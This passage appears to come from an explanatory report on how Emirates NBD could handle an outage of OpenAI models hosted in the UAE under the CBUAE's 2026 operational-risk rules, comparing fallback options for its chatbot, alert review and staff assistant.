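The episode gives Emirates NBD reason to think that the CBUAE would be flexible in a national emergency. Relying on this in a shorter failure would be risky, because if OpenAI's UAE service stopped for an afternoon, it would probably be running again before the regulator answered a request from the bank.

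### The 2026 regulation on operational risk

The CBUAE's new regulation on operational risk took effect on 14 September 2026, the day before AWS announced the permanent losses. It covers all licensed financial institutions. *UAE financial institutions face tougher resilience and outsourcing requirements under new rules*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggests that the war may have influenced the regulation.

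The regulation requires banks to identify their critical operations, those whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the bank or the financial system. *New UAE Central Bank rules target outages, fraud and cyberattacks* (Rasheed, 2026) lists payments, account access, salary processing and cards as examples. The bank's board approves a "tolerance for disruption" for each critical operation, which includes the longest acceptable interruption.

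The tolerance applies to the whole operation rather than to each program that supports it. Emirates NBD would therefore need a time limit for, say, blocking stolen cards, but not for GPT-5.5 itself. It would also have to check that customers could still block cards with the model switched off.

The main duties that bear on an AI supplier are these:

- **Outages.** The bank must notify the CBUAE within four hours of an event that significantly affects, or is likely to affect, a critical operation. Within 24 hours it must report the likely impact and when it expects to recover. It has 72 hours to report other high-severity incidents. Under the 2018 standards of the Central Bank of the UAE (2018), banks had 24 hours for the first notice.
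- **Suppliers.** If a supplier affects a critical operation, the bank must verify that the supplier is at least as resilient as the bank itself, according to Crowe. Where the arrangement is material to that operation, the bank also needs workable plans for the supplier's failure and for leaving it.
- **Testing.** The bank must test its continuity and recovery plans for critical operations at least once a year, under "severe but plausible" scenarios. An outside firm must also try to break into the systems behind critical functions, and the board must see the results, according to Gulf News' *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*.
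- **Recovery.** The bank has to restore the whole operation within its tolerance, so getting one system running again may not be enough.

The supplier check could be difficult with OpenAI. To judge how resilient the UAE service is, Emirates NBD would need to know how many sites it uses, how much spare GPU capacity they have and whether they share a power supply. None of this is public. The test scenarios are easier to choose, because since March a bank could hardly dismiss the loss of an entire cloud region as far-fetched.

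The CBUAE can remove the managers or directors of a bank that breaks the rules. Customers aren't automatically entitled to compensation for every interruption, but the bank is liable for losses that its own errors cause.

### What OpenAI publishes about outages

Neither OpenAI's help page on data residency nor its API documentation gives an uptime target for the UAE or explains what happens to requests when the local GPUs are down. Since OpenAI commits to running inference only in the region, the requests should presumably fail rather than go abroad, but a bank would want that written into its contract.

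OpenAI's status page reports availability only as an average across all models and customer tiers, but it also records regional failures. OpenAI's *Users in APAC region may face increased error in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an incident in the Asia-Pacific region on 4 September that lasted three hours and 46 minutes.

A failure could also start outside the UAE. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex all had more errors than usual on 25 July, in the company's fourth incident in four days. OpenAI may handle ChatGPT logins and routing abroad even for customers whose models run in the UAE, so a fault in another country could lock the bank's staff out of ChatGPT while every GPU in the UAE was working. Running the models locally can therefore add a point of failure for ChatGPT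 without removing the existing ones.

Large customers can pay for more reliability. A copy of the sales page for Scale Tier, which OpenAI sells for models older than GPT-5.6, lists a commitment to 99.9% uptime. That would allow about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but the page lists no separate commitment for the UAE. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, some enterprise contracts also give customers credits towards their bill when the service is too slow.

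The API lets customers switch regions themselves. With a suitable project, the bank's programmers could write a few lines of code that send a request to the European address whenever the UAE address returns an error. This would be convenient but quite dangerous, because the first outage could send thousands of customers' records abroad before anyone in compliance heard about it. A safer default is for the bank's software to switch only when a prompt contains no customer data.

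Emirates NBD hasn't disclosed any plan for a failure of the models, including whether it has a second supplier in the UAE.

### A failure on a Monday morning

Suppose OpenAI's models in the UAE stop running at 10 a.m. on a working Monday, while the bank's own systems still work. The bank uses the models to run a customer chatbot and a staff assistant, and to review alerts about possible financial crime. The table compares the bank's options.

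| Option | Customer chatbot | Alert review | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No chat, but the app's ordinary buttons work; the bank may have to notify the CBUAE if customers lose an essential service | Alerts pile up and some payments are late; a breach if the bank releases payments unchecked | Slower work; little compliance risk unless staff turn to unapproved tools |
| People take over | Long queues; no new data-sharing problem | Expensive and slow; no new data-sharing problem | Staff do the work by hand, as when it stops |
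| Second local model | Chat continues, perhaps with worse answers; another supplier to check and perhaps clear with the CBUAE | Review continues; the bank needs separate tests before the model may close alerts | Most help continues; the same access controls have to work |
| Send requests abroad | Good service; customer data needs approval and consent | Good service; approval and consent needed, and names are hard to remove | Good service; acceptable for work without customer data |

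#### The customer chatbot

If the chatbot handles 3,000 conversations an hour and an employee can handle ten, the bank would need 300 people to replace it. (All the chatbot's figures are invented.) With only 60 available, the bank could answer 600 customers an hour and would have 9,600 unanswered conversations by 2 p.m., so it should put urgent cases first. If a tenth of the conversations concern stolen cards or suspected fraud, 60 people can handle all 300 an hour and leave questions about merchants' names for later.

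Two things could upset this plan. The employees may rely on a GPT assistant that fails at the same time. If they lose the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among support agents, they would handle about 520 conversations an hour instead of 600. The contact centre may also fail, as ADCB's did in March along with its app, so employees are a fallback only if their telephones and customer records don't depend on the same data centre.

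Sending conversations abroad would give customers the best service, but the bank can't collect written consent from thousands of people during an outage. It could still send a model in Europe general questions, such as how long a customer has to dispute a payment. The software would have to keep out names and account details, which customers often type without being asked.

#### Alert review

Most alerts about past transactions can wait for a few hours, so stopping is a sensible response to a short failure. Payments that the bank holds for a sanctions check are more urgent. The ordinary screening software would still raise alerts. Payments without an alert could go through, and the rest would have to wait for an analyst.

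A long failure would be much more expensive. If 2,000 alerts arrive each day and the model normally closes 57% of them, as in the earlier example, people would have to read about 1,140 more each day. TikTok Pay's experts needed 12 minutes per case. At that rate, the extra alerts would take 228 hours, or the full working time of about 29 analysts. A bank would struggle to find that many trained people in a week.

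A second local model would help, but it might make different mistakes from GPT-5.5. In Huyut's sanctions test, each of the three models wrongly cleared people in a different way. Until the bank had tested the second model on the bank's own past alerts, it could use the model to summarise evidence and put the most worrying cases first, but not to close alerts.

This work is the hardest to justify moving abroad. Sanctions checks need real names, and asking a suspicious company's owner for consent at that point might warn him that the bank was looking at his payments.

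#### The staff assistant

Losing the assistant would mostly slow staff down. The compliance officer would have to read her 30-page PDF herself. Her saved conversations might also be unavailable, so the bank should already have any summary it needs as a record in its own systems.

The larger danger is that the employee pastes the document into a personal ChatGPT account to meet a deadline. The bank can reduce this risk by blocking such services on work computers and offering an approved alternative. That alternative could be a model run abroad for source code or a general presentation, but it has to be one run in the UAE for customers' papers.

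#### Choosing a second local model

The backup needs to be in a different data centre, preferably with a different owner. The bank might be able to run some of the same GPT models on reserved capacity in Microsoft's UAE region, which would reduce the testing needed. But if OpenAI's service also runs in Microsoft's buildings, one strike or power cut could stop both. Telnyx runs a different model, Kimi K2.6, on its own GPUs in Dubai. It accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so the bank would have to rewrite little code but would still have to test the model's answers.

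The CBUAE and Core42 have also launched a "sovereign financial cloud" for licensed institutions, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud*. The bank could run an open-weight model there if the cloud has suitable GPUs.

Whichever option it chose, the bank would have to complete the supplier checks and get any required non-objection before a failure. It should also send a small share of ordinary requests to the backup every day. If it tested the backup only once a year, an expired password or a changed address could stop it working months before it was needed.
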